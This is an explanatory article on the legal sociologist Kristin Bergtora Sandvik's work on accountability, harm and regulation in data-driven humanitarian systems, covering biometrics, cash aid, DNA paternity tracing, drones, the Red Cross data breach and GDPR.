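# Kristin Bergtora Sandvik on accountability and legal regulation of data-driven humanitarian systems

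## What does Sandvik study, and what does accountability mean in humanitarian aid?

Humanitarian aid is the food, shelter, medical care and protection that outside organisations provide to people caught in wars, disasters and displacement. Many of these organisations now rely on data. They register recipients by fingerprint or iris scan, pay them through digital cash systems, and report results to funders in numbers. Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, a Norwegian sociologist of law, studies who answers for the harm when such systems go wrong, and whether the law can make anyone do so.

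Sandvik earned a doctorate in law at Harvard in 2008 with a dissertation on refugee resettlement in Kampala, Uganda. According to her University of Oslo profile, she works mainly through interviews, observation and the analysis of legal and policy texts. She was at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) from 2009 to 2025, according to her archived staff page there, *Kristin Bergtora Sandvik*. Her author page at the Norwegian publisher Cappelen Damm, also titled *Kristin Bergtora Sandvik*, lists her current posts as a chair in sociology of law at the University of Oslo and a second professorship at the law faculty in Tromsø.

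### A sociologist's questions about law

A doctrinal lawyer asks what the rules are and how they apply, such as whether international humanitarian law or human rights law governs a given killing in war. Humanitarian law tolerates some incidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage, while human rights law allows lethal force only against an imminent danger of serious violence. In *Bringing Law into the Political Sociology of Humanitarianism*, Lohne and Sandvik (2017) ask who in this dispute is pressing for one body of law over the other, what biases come with each side's expertise, and what changes in everyday military and aid work as a result.

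Lohne and Sandvik borrow the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore's idea of the "semi-autonomous social field", a setting whose members make their own rules and can get one another to obey them, but are also subject to outside law. A refugee camp is an example. The host state's law applies there, at least on paper, but the agency's registration rules and the donor's contract may matter more to someone queuing for rations. So Lohne and Sandvik study contracts, financial policies and handbooks as legal objects alongside treaties. They want to know what authority aid organisations have, where it comes from, and what constrains it.

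### Who delivers aid, and to whom they answer

The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, created in 1992, is the sector's main coordinating body. It brings together UN agencies such as the refugee agency UNHCR and the World Food Programme, the Red Cross bodies, and consortia of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). It operates alongside many local NGOs, government aid agencies and private companies, whose place in the sector is controversial. Delivering a single ration can involve several of these organisations. A government funds a UN agency, which contracts an NGO to hand out the food, and the NGO checks identities with a private company's software.

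Upward accountability means answering to the donors and governments at the top of that chain, and downward accountability means answering to the recipients at the bottom. A dissatisfied donor can withhold the next grant, but a recipient can't vote the agency out and usually can't go to a competitor. In *The Humanitarian Quest for Accountability* (2016), Sandvik and her frequent co-author Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, a Danish researcher at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, point out that nobody elects humanitarians and that they have few legal obligations towards the communities they claim to work for. Aid workers themselves complain that accountability schemes lean towards donors, but they disagree deeply about what "good enough accountability" would look like and what is worth paying for.

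Law only partly fills the gap. Hard law consists of rules that a court or regulator can enforce, and no binding treaty regulates a right to humanitarian assistance. The sector has plenty of soft law, such as codes of conduct, handbooks, declarations and technical standards. A well-known example is the Sphere Project, which aid organisations launched in 1996 to set minimum standards for disaster response. Soft law can become binding over time through a treaty or the settled practice of states. Lohne and Sandvik warn that it can also weaken formal accountability, and that aid recipients rarely take part in drafting it. Privileges and immunities are a further barrier because they protect UN bodies and some other international organisations from national courts and regulators. Most NGOs and private vendors lack this protection.

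Many agencies also call recipients rights-holders, but a right requires someone to owe a duty, and the agencies say that is the state. Lohne and Sandvik find this position hardest to defend for UNHCR, which decides claims to refugee status and manages camps for years. A person who disputes one of those decisions is told about rights against a state that did not make it. Lohne and Sandvik treat why humanitarians "seem to live well with this contradiction" as a question for research.

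### Three accountability technologies

Sandvik's first main argument concerns UNHCR. In the edited volume *UNHCR and the Struggle for Accountability*, Sandvik and Lindskov Jacobsen (2016) use the phrase "technologies of accountability" for management and digital tools that an agency adopts partly to become more accountable. They describe UNHCR's relationships with aid recipients, host governments, the partners who carry out its projects, donors, its own Executive Committee and the UN General Assembly. A tool that satisfies one of these parties may not help another.

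Two years later, Lindskov Jacobsen and Sandvik (2018), in *UNHCR and the pursuit of international protection*, examined three such tools: results-based management, biometrics and cash aid. They reject the assumption that the tools serve donors' requests and refugees' protection needs equally well. Their stronger claim is that a technical solution and the problem it is supposed to solve take shape together, which they call co-production. Once an agency has a tool that measures certain things, it comes to understand protection as those things and overlooks the rest.

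Under results-based management, which came first, an agency sets objectives, attaches measurable indicators to them, and judges its programmes by the figures. According to a paper on UNHCR reform that shares the book's title, *UNCHR and the Struggle for Accountability*, the agency began to call itself a human rights organisation around 1993, adopted results-based management in 1998, and started its Standards and Indicators Initiative in 2002. By the time the paper was written, talk of results had largely replaced talk of rights.

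The agency had good reasons for the change. Dunlop (2011), in *Indications of progress?*, a study that UNHCR itself published, describes UN audits from the mid-1990s that covered operations in 28 countries and found unexplained spending, poor control of property and ineffective distribution of relief. In Nairobi, investigators uncovered a scheme to extort money from refugees in return for resettlement abroad, and implicated more than 70 people, including UNHCR employees. Headcounts were also unreliable. The official estimate for one camp in north-west Somalia was 87,000 people until a 1987 census showed that it was 55,000 too high.

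UNHCR responded with a guide of more than 300 pages and 154 indicators, meant for 111 camps and for operations in cities and areas of return. Field staff gather the figures, partly from other organisations' records, and managers use them to plan and to compare operations. Donors and other stakeholders see selected summaries in the agency's annual appeals and reports, but UNHCR does not publish the raw data. It also does not rank its operations, and Dunlop connects this reluctance to rank with the agency's delicate position among states that fund it, host its camps, or both.

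Most indicators are proxies. In Dunlop's example, the share of girls in primary school can stand for gender equity. If a camp reaches 90 per cent, a donor learns that the programme is doing well. But a girl whom a teacher has turned away learns nothing she can use, because the percentage does not record why she is missing or name an official who must reply to her. UNHCR's guide lists refugees among the people to whom the indicators should make the agency accountable, but Dunlop doubts that they can do this. She adds that an organisation that collects data on itself has an interest in playing down bad results, and that a yes-or-no answer can hide a contested judgement.

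Biometrics, by contrast, make the individual body visible. With a fingerprint or iris scan, the agency can check whether a person has already registered or collected a ration. That matters to donors, because double registration and "ghost" family members had been common ways of inflating aid. In 2013 UNHCR and the World Food Programme began to pilot biometric checks on food distribution in part of Kakuma camp in Kenya. The agency can verify the recipient, but the recipient has no matching way to verify the agency, for example by finding out who else has seen the scan. In a chapter of the 2016 book, Lindskov Jacobsen argues that biometrics may for this reason create new accountability problems, above all over how the data is used and stored. Errors and misuse can be serious, but they are a separate problem from this asymmetry.

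Cash aid replaces sacks of food with money, often on a card or through a phone. It gives recipients some choice over what to buy, and it gives the agency and its funders a record of each transfer. Someone must still decide who qualifies. In a conference version of their article, Sandvik and Lindskov Jacobsen considered a possible shift from legal protection to protection based on data and "proxy-means testing", which estimates a household's poverty from traits such as family size or housing. A person denied refugee status can argue that she meets the definition in the 1951 Refugee Convention, but a family whose score just misses the cutoff has no such text to argue from and may not know which trait counted against it.

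The tools also build on one another. Cash systems need a reliable way to identify the payee, which biometrics provide, and both produce figures for the results framework. A donor can then trace money to a verified person and see an outcome. None of this requires a complaints office, a deadline for replies or a body that could overturn a decision. Some agencies add these, but the reporting works without them. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, though it concerns only how the systems are designed and does not establish how often recipients go unheard in practice.

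### DNA as an accountability technology

A later case is a harder test of the argument, because the technology is aimed directly at wrongs against aid recipients. Sexual exploitation and abuse by aid workers caused global scandals in 2002, over cases in West Africa, and in 2018, over the conduct of Oxfam staff in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. Andrew MacLeod, a former aid worker and campaigner, proposed tracing the foreign fathers of children born from such conduct. A geneticist compares the child's DNA with profiles in public genealogy databases, finds relatives, and uses the family tree to identify the father. Lawyers can then advise the mother or child on a claim. Test cases in the Philippines found fathers from Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain, according to Euronews' *Humanitarian aid workers who fathered children abroad tracked down using DNA* (2021). The test involved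 six people and identified four fathers, and some child support followed.

Sandvik objected at once, describing the plan as "turning a child's body into evidence" in Devex's *Experts criticize new DNA project designed to track sex offenders* and asking whether humanitarians should become the police. She also said it compromised the child's digital body, her term for the data that represent a person in aid databases and may determine their access to aid. Once a DNA profile is in a commercial database, she argued, the child no longer controls it. She developed the critique with Jasmine-Kim Westendorf, a scholar of international relations, in *Safeguarding Sex* (Sandvik and Westendorf 2023), an article on what they call "humanitarian genomic accountability". They treat the project as a quick technical answer to an institutional failure and argue that it is unlikely to prevent abuse, may harm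 the people who take part, and could crowd out better measures.

MacLeod replied that all participants give full and informed consent, and that the aid sector often uses the fear of retraumatising victims as an excuse for doing nothing. Susan Bartels, a Canadian clinician who has studied children of peacekeepers in Haiti and advises the project, made the stronger point that the burden of proof currently falls on the woman or girl, who in most cases cannot meet it without DNA evidence.

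The project's own research supplies the best evidence for the critics. The project's web page, King's College London's *InterSEC:Action*, reports from UN statistics that locally employed staff and contractors account for 60 per cent of allegations. Yet the project's planned follow-up study in Sierra Leone was to recruit six adults who believed that their fathers were white or Western European. The reason for that choice was the makeup of the genealogy databases. Hear Their Cries, a campaign group that supports the method, acknowledges in *Could genealogy websites help catch aid worker sex abusers?* that the databases mostly cover people of European ancestry. The method also reaches only cases in which a child was born. The claim about co-production holds up well here, because the problem comes to be defined around the Western fathers whom the tool can find.

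Recent court rulings support the view that the method can help the people concerned. In October 2025 seven Kenyans proved in a London court that British men who had worked at an army base in Kenya were their fathers, which opened the way to British citizenship. The BBC's *Kenyans prove paternity case against UK soldiers* reports that this was the first time anyone had proved paternity in this way in a UK court. Several of the people behind the aid-worker project took part in the case. Solicitors Journal's *High Court makes declaration of parentage against former BATUK soldier* describes a June 2026 ruling against a former soldier who first told the court he had never met the mother and then challenged the DNA evidence.

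Six of the seven fathers in the 2025 case had served as soldiers and the other was a contractor; none was an aid worker. All had been at one known base, and Harcourt Chambers' *High Court makes declarations of parentage in an unprecedented case* describes how the High Court made disclosure orders to help pursue them. An aid worker who has moved between employers and countries would be harder to pursue. The claimants won recognition of a family tie, which may bring money and a passport, but no employer had to answer for abuse.

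### Does better data help recipients?

Supporters of reporting systems can reply to Sandvik and her co-authors that problems must be recorded before anyone can correct them. Tighter control from above would have protected the refugees whom the Nairobi extortion ring preyed on. More recently, shared reporting has brought cases of abuse to light. CHS Alliance, a network of aid organisations concerned with accountability, asked two dozen organisations to log sexual abuse, exploitation and harassment by aid workers between October 2022 and September 2023. They reported 133 incidents against aid recipients and staff, and one survivor in five was under 18, according to Devex's *New data reveals sexual abuse remains a cancer in the aid sector*. By comparison, the UN has acknowledged only 2,000 allegations since 2003, according to King's College London.

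The critics' evidence is about what happens to the information afterwards. ICAI, Britain's aid watchdog, examined the government's campaign against abuse in the sector in *The UK’s approach to safeguarding in the humanitarian sector*. It found that the campaign particularly emphasised accountability to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office itself, which risked putting accountability to victims and survivors second. Sandvik and Lindskov Jacobsen had described the same bias towards donors at UNHCR, but here it appeared in a programme meant to protect recipients. Neither the incident counts nor ICAI's finding measures how many people who complain obtain a remedy, the figure that would do most to settle the dispute.

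In the CHS Alliance data, a quarter of the perpetrators held management positions, so a recipient who reports abuse to the agency may be reporting it to the abuser's subordinates. Asmita Naik was on a team whose work in 2001 preceded the first global scandal over sex for aid, in West Africa. She argued then that only a humanitarian watchdog could give victims redress. In *Tackling sexual exploitation and abuse by aid workers*, Naik (2022) judged that independent accountability was needed as much as it had been twenty years earlier, and was less likely than ever.

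## How can data systems harm the people who receive aid?

Harm from a database is harder to recognise than abuse by an aid worker, because the staff may have followed every rule and the system may have worked as its designers intended. In *Do no harm* (2017), Sandvik, Lindskov Jacobsen and Sean Martin McDonald, a lawyer and technology executive, tried to define such harm. The title is an old principle of aid work, which appears in the Sphere standards as a duty not to expose people to further harm through one's own actions.

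### Managing a risk and introducing one

Sandvik and her co-authors use "humanitarian experimentation" to mean the use of untested approaches on people in crisis, usually presented as innovation. They don't call a method experimental just because staff use it in a dangerous or chaotic place, if staff already know that it works. All aid work is uncertain, and an untested tool adds to that uncertainty.

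Suppose an agency trucks grain into a flooded district but gives it only to people whom a new fingerprint scanner recognises. The flood created a danger of hunger, and the agency has now added another, because a faulty scanner can deny a family food that is available. Most industries whose products can injure people have to prove those products are safe before selling them widely. Sandvik and her co-authors find that aid agencies do not hold data tools to that rule. They do not object to testing itself. In a shorter version of their paper for a Red Cross blog, they describe humanitarian innovation as often "human experimentation without accountability", and argue that calling it "innovation" lets agencies sidestep the laws on human trials.

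They give several reasons why well-meaning organisations do this. In an emergency, trying anything seems better than doing nothing. Consent means little when the person giving it needs food. The start-up motto "fail fast" appeals to people who will not be harmed by the failure. Partnerships make it even less clear who is responsible, because a company can test ideas under the UN's legal immunity while the UN leaves product development to the company. They also compare agencies that scan people in ration queues to British colonial administrators in Bengal, who took fingerprints to stop pensioners from collecting their money twice. The comparison shows that the two practices share a purpose, but not that they cause the same harm.

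Most earlier writing on aid technology dealt with the harm done when systems break down. Sandvik and her co-authors add that systems can also do harm when they work as intended. A woman may lose a ration if a scanner fails to recognise her. Better engineering reduces that risk, but it can increase the risk that the scanner helps a hostile government find her.

### Biometrics at UNHCR

UNHCR first tried biometric registration in 2002, as a mandatory part of a programme for Afghans returning from Pakistan, and later used biometrics at more than 125 sites. A 2014 assessment by UNHCR and the World Food Programme reported that network failures had delayed, disrupted or cancelled food distribution in camps in Kenya. Technical faults also left some recipients "inactivated" or "pending" in the system, making it harder for them to get aid. A false match carries a similar risk because it can make a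 new arrival look like someone already registered.

These harms are the best documented in the article because the agencies reported them. But the article does not say how many people missed a ration, or how often people lost one under the older paper lists, so it is hard to tell whether biometrics made access to food less reliable overall.

The example of success comes from the Dadaab camps, also in Kenya. The system there compared refugees' biometric data with that of Kenyan citizens, whom the state had registered for elections. A match could reveal a citizen who was collecting refugee rations. The system also linked an aid database to state records when governments increasingly associated migration with terrorism. Sandvik and her co-authors infer a danger to refugees from this link, but do not identify anyone the Kenyan authorities harmed because of it.

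Data systems can endanger people even without a technical malfunction, as events in Bangladesh show. UNHCR collected biometrics from Rohingya who had fled persecution in Myanmar in 2017. Many of them protested, partly because they feared that the data would reach the government they had fled. *Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies* (Fast, 2026) recounts that it did, several years later.

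### Phone records and Ebola

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, academics, journalists and aid organisations pressed for access to phone companies' call detail records, which show who called whom, when and from where. The World Economic Forum's *Can mobile data help fight Ebola?* (2014) reported 89 mobile phones for every 100 people in Africa, a continent with little other data. Supporters hoped the records would help coordinate the response and speed up contact tracing, in which health workers look for everyone a patient may have infected.

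Call records cannot trace Ebola contacts. The virus passes through an infected person's body fluids, while a call record gives only the approximate location of a phone. Two phones in the same part of Monrovia on the same afternoon might belong to a patient and her nurse, or to strangers who never met. Sandvik and her co-authors also do not think that missing data was the main problem. Many Liberians distrusted their health institutions, and no single body, such as a health ministry, ran the response. Sandvik and her co-authors call the debate over privacy a "red herring" because they think it was more harmful that organisations spent scarce time and money on ineffective data work and then had to deal with data sets that contradicted one another.

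That argument rules out contact tracing, but supporters also proposed a more modest use. The commentary *Containing the Ebola Outbreak* (2014) suggested using the records to map population movement, such as which towns people travel between and how restrictions change their routes. Approximate locations are enough for this. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, later analysed 1.8 billion call records from Sierra Leone, and the authorities used the results to manage containment, according to *Anonymity Preserving IoT-Based COVID-19 and Other Infectious Disease Contact Tracing Model*. Those records date from June and July 2015, so they are weak evidence of how useful the data could have been in the autumn of 2014, when the appeals for access were strongest.

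The article's boldest claim is that the humanitarian community "likely accessed CDRs [call detail records] illegally". Another passage states without qualification that the effort broke a wide range of laws. The article refers to telecom, data protection and tort law in general, but names no operator, statute or court ruling. The section builds on McDonald's earlier paper about Liberia, *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster* (2016). When McDonald announced that paper on a mailing list, he was more careful, writing that the practice "likely violates" West African data laws, which he called well developed but under-implemented.

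The Economist's *Ebola and big data* (2014) reported that Flowminder, a group of epidemiologists, was negotiating with local mobile operators for access to their data. The industry's trade body, the GSMA, had worked on legal codes for access and was leading the requests. A month later, the World Economic Forum noted that efforts to share the data had met obstacles. These accounts answer part of the charge, since they show that the researchers were asking openly. But Sandvik and her co-authors maintain that organisations did get the records in some places. Even with an operator's permission, a transfer could have been illegal if the operator had no right to pass on its customers' data. The charge is plausible, but proving it would require identifying a specific transfer and the law it broke.

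### Cargo drones

Cargo drones were still at the trial stage when the article appeared. In Maseru, Lesotho, the start-up Matternet flew blood samples from clinics to hospitals for HIV testing. In Lilongwe, Malawi, it spent a week adapting its drones to the terrain and checking that they could fly safely over densely populated areas before its first official test launch. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran a trial with Matternet in Papua New Guinea in 2014 for its work on drug-resistant tuberculosis. The drones were faster than ground transport and local people seemed supportive, but two of the six prototypes were lost, staff had to swap the batteries, and the maximum range was 28 kilometres.

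A falling drone can injure someone. Losing its cargo can leave a patient without a diagnosis and compromise personal data, because human biological material counts as personal data. The article reports no injuries from these flights, and one purpose of a trial is to find out that prototypes get lost. The two-week schedule in Lilongwe is more troubling, because the people living under the flights had little say in how much testing was enough.

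Sandvik and her co-authors worry that even successful drone projects could leave Africans carrying much of the risk of testing a product for richer markets. Drone companies need flight hours and a safety record, which are hard to build in the crowded and closely regulated airspace of Europe and North America. The founder of Zipline, which delivers blood by drone in Rwanda, said that proving the service there would speed up adoption in the United States. Africans might also gain a great deal from drones. The article cites a UNICEF figure of about 10,000 children in Malawi who died of HIV-related diseases in 2014. But Sandvik and her co-authors argue that the choice is not between drones and nothing, and that promoters who claim Africa needs drones more than roads obscure the question of how best to spend the money.

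### Three kinds of harm

The authors sort the harm into three categories and consider recipients and organisations separately. They offer this scheme as a starting point and leave parts of it blank. The table lists their main examples.

| Harm | For recipients | For organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of harm | A system favours the people its designers had in mind and exposes others to exclusion or misuse of their data | Unequal access to data changes which organisations have money and influence, and may compromise their impartiality |
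| Resource scarcity | Money and staff go to an unproven tool instead of aid that works | Managers begin to count data collected, or commercial uses, as results |
| Legal liability and reputational damage | Someone violates their data rights and they have little recourse | Lawsuits, failed operations and loss of public trust |

Resource scarcity is the most useful of these categories because it covers harm without an identifiable victim. Nobody can identify the Ebola patients who went untreated while a team reconciled phone data, for example, so this kind of harm is also the hardest to prove. The authors put the burden of proof on the organisation, which should show what an intervention has achieved before and how it compares with other forms of aid. They also call for a legal review. They concede that harms depend heavily on context and are difficult to predict. In *From Principle to Practice*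 (2017), an essay for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, the same three authors add that people often don't know how to measure the potential for such harm.

### The digital body

A recipient may go without food if a fault deactivates her record, even though she is standing at the counter, and a hostile official who reads the record may learn where she lives. Both dangers concern what Sandvik called the "digital body" in her objection to the DNA project. Fast describes it as a "body double" for the physical person. Its four aspects are a person's legal status, how legible she is to the agency, her family relationships, and her membership of a group that the agency classes as vulnerable, such as children.

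Sandvik developed the idea partly by writing about wearable devices. One winner of UNICEF's 2015 "Wearables for Good" competition was Khushi Baby, a necklace with a chip that tracks an infant's immunisations. It later grew into what Sandvik calls a "sophisticated biometric surveillance platform", with data on babies, mothers, families and health workers. In *Humanitarian Wearables and the Future of Aid in the Global Data Economy* (2020), Sandvik argued that the data, not the device, would over time become the real product. If recipients' data has market value, they are giving something too, even though donors and agencies present aid as a one-way gift. This was a forecast, and the essay does not describe anyone selling such data.

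OpenGlobalRights' *Protecting children's digital bodies through rights* lists more immediate dangers. Armed groups could get hold of children's data, and someone could use a child's device to listen in on relatives and carers. The harm may also come long after the emergency, when a child whose data was recorded for a vaccination campaign has grown up with a record they never agreed to.

Sandvik (2023) generalises from these observations in *Humanitarian Extractivism*, arguing that data extraction in aid shifts power towards states, companies and humanitarian organisations. A 2013 report by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, had predicted that power would instead shift from headquarters to the people agencies assist. Sandvik reasons that people in crisis can hardly refuse to supply data about their bodies, because aid increasingly depends on it. Agencies then pool the data in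 very large systems. UNHCR's platform, PRIMES, can exchange data with the World Food Programme's SCOPE, with state registries and with private companies. These connections may save recipients from registering again, but they also give intruders more ways in, a result Sandvik calls the "centralisation of vulnerability".

### The Red Cross breach

One of the book's main examples is a cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). On 18 January 2022, the ICRC determined that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had supplied the data. Those affected included missing people, their families and detainees, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). The hackers also obtained the logins of about 2,000 staff and volunteers,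 as The NonProfit Times' *Cyberattack On ICRC Compromises Data on 515,000 Clients* reported.

The ICRC published an unusually frank account in February. The hackers had entered on 9 November 2021, 70 days before they were discovered, through a flaw that the ICRC had not patched in time. Encryption did not protect the data, because the intruders could pose as legitimate users. The ICRC presumed they had copied the files, but had no conclusive evidence that anyone had published or traded them. Nobody asked for a ransom. Devex's *ICRC says hack was state-like in nature* reports that Massimo Marelli, the ICRC's head of data protection, said the attack fitted the profile of a state or "state-like" hacker. Neither the culprit nor the motive was known.

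The ICRC immediately took the servers offline, which caused a second harm by disrupting Restoring Family Links, a service through which the Red Cross and Red Crescent reunited an average of 12 missing people a day with their families. Staff improvised a basic tracing service and began informing affected people by phone, letter and public announcement, sometimes travelling to remote communities. The ICRC added two-factor authentication and better threat detection, and required outside penetration tests before going back online. By late June it had relaunched all the servers, though not yet at full capacity, and was inviting worried people to discuss withdrawing their data, according to the ICRC's *Cyber security incident* (2022).

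The breach strongly supports the point about centralisation, because one late patch exposed people who had trusted dozens of separate national societies. Many of these people had good reason not to be found. The breach is a weaker example of extraction, because these families gave their details to find someone, and tracing services need names and places. Pooling the data across borders also helps to match a mother's enquiry in one country with her son's in another.

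### Do "experimentation" and "extraction" fit?

In a favourable note on Sandvik's book, Andrea Düchting of the Centre for Humanitarian Action describes a sector marked by "massive experimentation and extractive practices" that long neglected the risks and often harmed people in crisis. Larissa Fast, a University of Manchester scholar who has also worked in aid policy, reviewed the book alongside two other books on digital aid. Fast found their analyses convincing but thinks all three select cases that show technology at its worst. She also wanted more practical advice than Sandvik gives.

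Her counterexamples come from the Ebola response, which the 2017 article had used as a warning. Many frontline health workers had no phone credit or stable connection, so they sent in no figures. Others took the lack of reports to mean there were no cases, which slowed containment. Elsewhere, a text-message platform collected rumours about the disease so that organisations could quickly correct them by text and local radio. In the first example, people suffered because data was missing, and the taxonomy of harms has no obvious place for this kind of harm.

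Faster aid does not by itself refute the charge of experimentation, because a medicine that works may still have needed a trial. Sandvik and her co-authors mention the claim that biometrics speeds up registration, but object that nobody has properly tested such claims. Their evidence better supports calling biometrics "unevaluated" than "untested", since it is in use at more than 125 sites.

Parts of the humanitarian sector have also adopted the word "experimentation". Elrha's *Principles and ethics*, guidance for humanitarian innovators, uses the term "responsible experimentation" and ties it to doing no harm. In *Five Ethical Principles for Humanitarian Innovation*, Batali, Christopher and Drew describe a "good enough" approach that UNHCR developed with the group CTEN, in which refugees control the experiment. Refugee control partly answers the objection about power, but evidence is still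 needed because a scanner that refugees chose can still turn someone away from a food queue.

"Extraction" fits best where someone uses the data for a purpose that the aid did not require. Matching refugees against a national register in Dadaab is a reasonable example, and the Rohingya data that reached Myanmar is a clear one. Even then, the same record may have helped the recipient get food sooner, so the word describes who gained power over the data but not whether the recipient was worse off overall.

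Fast points out that old records can also help descendants trace a family's flight or prosecutors document deaths. But keeping the records leaves them exposed, and some recipients in Ukraine have asked organisations to delete their data. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. USAID had paid for much of the sector's data infrastructure for years, and Fast sees no clear answer to who will maintain these systems now, or whether data protection will survive as organisations decide which jobs to cut.

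## What do ethics codes and data protection rules offer a recipient who is harmed?

Aid organisations have responded to these dangers mainly by writing ethical principles. O'Mathúna and Hunt (2018) published a discussion with Sandvik and others that described both aid workers and scholars as in the "early stages" of framing the problems technology posed. In *The Ambivalent Juridification of Humanitarian Space*, Sandvik (2024) wrote that the sector had spent the previous decade on technology ethics without gaining strong ways to enforce it.

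### Organisations that judge themselves

In *Ungovernable or Humanitarian Experimentation?*, an essay on generative AI, Sandvik and Lidén (2023) point out that agencies maintain their own ethical principles and weigh them against their other interests. Their example is the Inter-Agency Standing Committee's 2023 *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action*. Under the guidance, organisations must be accountable for how they manage data, in accordance with the rules that apply to them. For a UN agency that national law cannot reach, those rules are largely its own policies.

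Suppose a host government wants a list of newly arrived refugees before it lets an agency into a camp. The agency's privacy principles are a reason to refuse, but people in the camp are hungry. The managers who decide badly want access, they are applying principles their own organisation adopted, and their colleagues will later judge whether sharing the list was justified. They may decide well, but the refugees on the list cannot get anyone outside the agency to review the decision. Sandvik and Lidén quote the aid worker Meg Sattler, who describes humanitarian work as "self-monitored against non-enforceable standards for which nobody is held accountable".

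The guidance is still useful. Kreutzer, Orbinski and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical implications related to processing of personal data and artificial intelligence*, describe it as a comprehensive framework with usable assessment tools. An office that follows it will probably make fewer mistakes. Organisations can also restrain themselves, as Oxfam did when it stopped using biometrics in 2015 while it assessed the risks, though Kreutzer and colleagues call such decisions rare.

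The code of conduct for humanitarian drones has a similar history. Patrick Meier, who saw half a dozen drone teams arrive within a week of one disaster, told SciDev.Net that he searched for existing codes, found none, and founded a network to draft one. Several dozen humanitarian organisations contributed to it, according to WeRobotics' *The Cargo Drone Code of Conduct* (2019). In 2019, five years after Médecins Sans Frontières tested cargo drones in Papua New Guinea, WeRobotics was exploring whether to extend the code to them.

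Sandvik's criticism of the drone industry concerns law more than codes. In The Cipher Brief's *The Whimper Not Bang of Humanitarian Drones*, she wrote that test flights of the kind companies make abroad would not be legal over crowded Western cities. A voluntary code cannot replace an aviation regulator, and it does not pay for damage. *Drones for Good?* (Sandvik, Jumbert and Lohne, 2018) describes how a drone belonging to the UN peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo crashed on farmland and destroyed farmers' fields. Eight months later the mission had not collected the debris, and it severely delayed compensating the farmers. The mission is not an aid agency, but it shares the UN's immunity, so the farmers could not ask a local court to speed up the payment.

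### AI ethics as "aid talk"

AI set off another round of discussion. Sandvik (2024), in *Framing Humanitarian AI Conversations*, finds these conversations too similar and too open-ended. She wants participants to define their questions before they look for answers. Those questions include whether there should be a separate humanitarian AI ethics and what it would be for.

Her paper sorts the conversations into four frames: perspectives on technology, AI imaginaries (people's ideas of what AI is or will become), experimentation, and ethics itself. If a chatbot tells refugees where to collect food, for example, one manager may object to testing unproven software on refugees, while another fears a future in which machines replace aid workers. Both call their worry ethical, and a new list of principles could satisfy both managers without resolving either concern.

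A review by Kreutzer and colleagues provides some evidence that academic studies of data ethics in humanitarian crises are alike. Of the 218 studies reviewed, 134 raised the concern that personal or sensitive data might inadvertently reach third parties, and only four had an author from a low-income country. But slightly over half drew on real examples, so the literature is less abstract than Sandvik's complaint might suggest. However, the review covered journal articles, and much of what she criticises takes place in meetings and policy papers.

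A year later Sandvik (2025), in *Calibrating AI/d talk*, treated AI as a buzzword in "aid talk", practitioners' and commentators' discussions of the means and ends of assistance, and dated "peak hype" to 2024. AI use has since become routine, but organisations lag behind. Attia, Maddah and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI readiness in a humanitarian and development ecosystem*, cite a January 2026 survey in which 95.3 per cent of humanitarian professionals had used AI for work, but organisational integration stood at 9 per cent. In their own survey of 83 people working in aid and development in Qatar, attitudes towards AI scored 90.8 out of 100, while governance and safeguards scored 43.6, the lowest of the organisational measures. The sample was small and recruited through professional networks, but the results fit Sandvik's picture of a sector where talk about ethics has developed faster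 than rules that staff can use.

Rights have also been a buzzword. Older humanitarian thinking treated aid as a response to need, while a rights-based approach treats it as something a person can claim. *The afterlife of buzzwords* (2021), by Kaja Borchgrevink and Sandvik, traces this idea through the humanitarian sector. Lohne and Sandvik had already noted the approach's weak point, which is that agencies call people rights-holders but leave the matching duty to the state.

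Sandvik and Lidén report that some commentators now want to revive the approach for AI and tie it to existing human rights treaties. A treaty is a stronger basis for a claim than an agency's own principles. But a refugee who loses her ration still has to know whether her claim is against the host state, the agency or both, and a revived approach that doesn't settle this would repeat the old problem.

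### What the GDPR changed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018, gives people enforceable rights over data about them. They can demand a copy, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data deleted. National data protection authorities hear complaints free of charge, and can fine an organisation or order it to stop using data. People can also sue for compensation.

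Sandvik credits the regulation with transforming the role of data protection in aid programmes, and Kreutzer and colleagues also find that it led many organisations to change their practice. Whether it applies depends mainly on where the organisation is established. A Somali refugee in a Kenyan camp can in principle use it against a Danish NGO, but it generally doesn't cover a small Kenyan NGO that works only in Kenya.

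Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, offers an early example of what a regulator can do in an emergency. In April 2020 its public health institute launched Smittestopp, a COVID-19 app that tracked users' locations by GPS and their contacts by Bluetooth, and stored the data centrally. In June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority warned that it intended to ban the processing because it considered the intrusion disproportionate. The institute disagreed, but it stopped collecting data and deleted what it held.

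Sandvik's *The Norwegian COVID-19 Tracing App Experiment* (2021) draws lessons from the episode for governance and civic activism. As in the aid projects that she calls experimentation, an institution had introduced an unproven tool during a crisis. But in Norway an outside body could stop the tool within two months, without any user having to prove an injury first. Norwegians could also decline the app and still buy groceries, while a refugee who declines an iris scan may go without food.

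Unlike the Norwegian institute, the UN is immune from legal process under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, unless it waives that immunity. Twigt (2023), in *Doing Refugee Right(s) with Technologies?*, explains that UNHCR is therefore immune from domestic and regional legislation, although it has human rights responsibilities under international law and holds biometric data on at least 8 million people. She adds that international organisations' data protection policies would set mediocre standards compared with EU law even if someone could enforce them.

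Immunity also affects what the public learns. The GDPR generally requires an organisation to report a serious data breach to its regulator within 72 hours, but Sandvik notes that UN bodies may use their immunities to avoid reporting cybersecurity incidents. Organisations with immunities can still choose to be open, as the Red Cross did when it published a detailed account of its 2022 breach.

Many organisations that no regulator supervises have copied data protection standards into their policies. An essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog objects that they did so "without the same oversight or liability", and calls it negligent to think that self-enforcement is enough. The criticism is fair about remedies, but copied rules can still prevent harm, for example by leading an agency to collect less data.

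### Law "displaced" by technology
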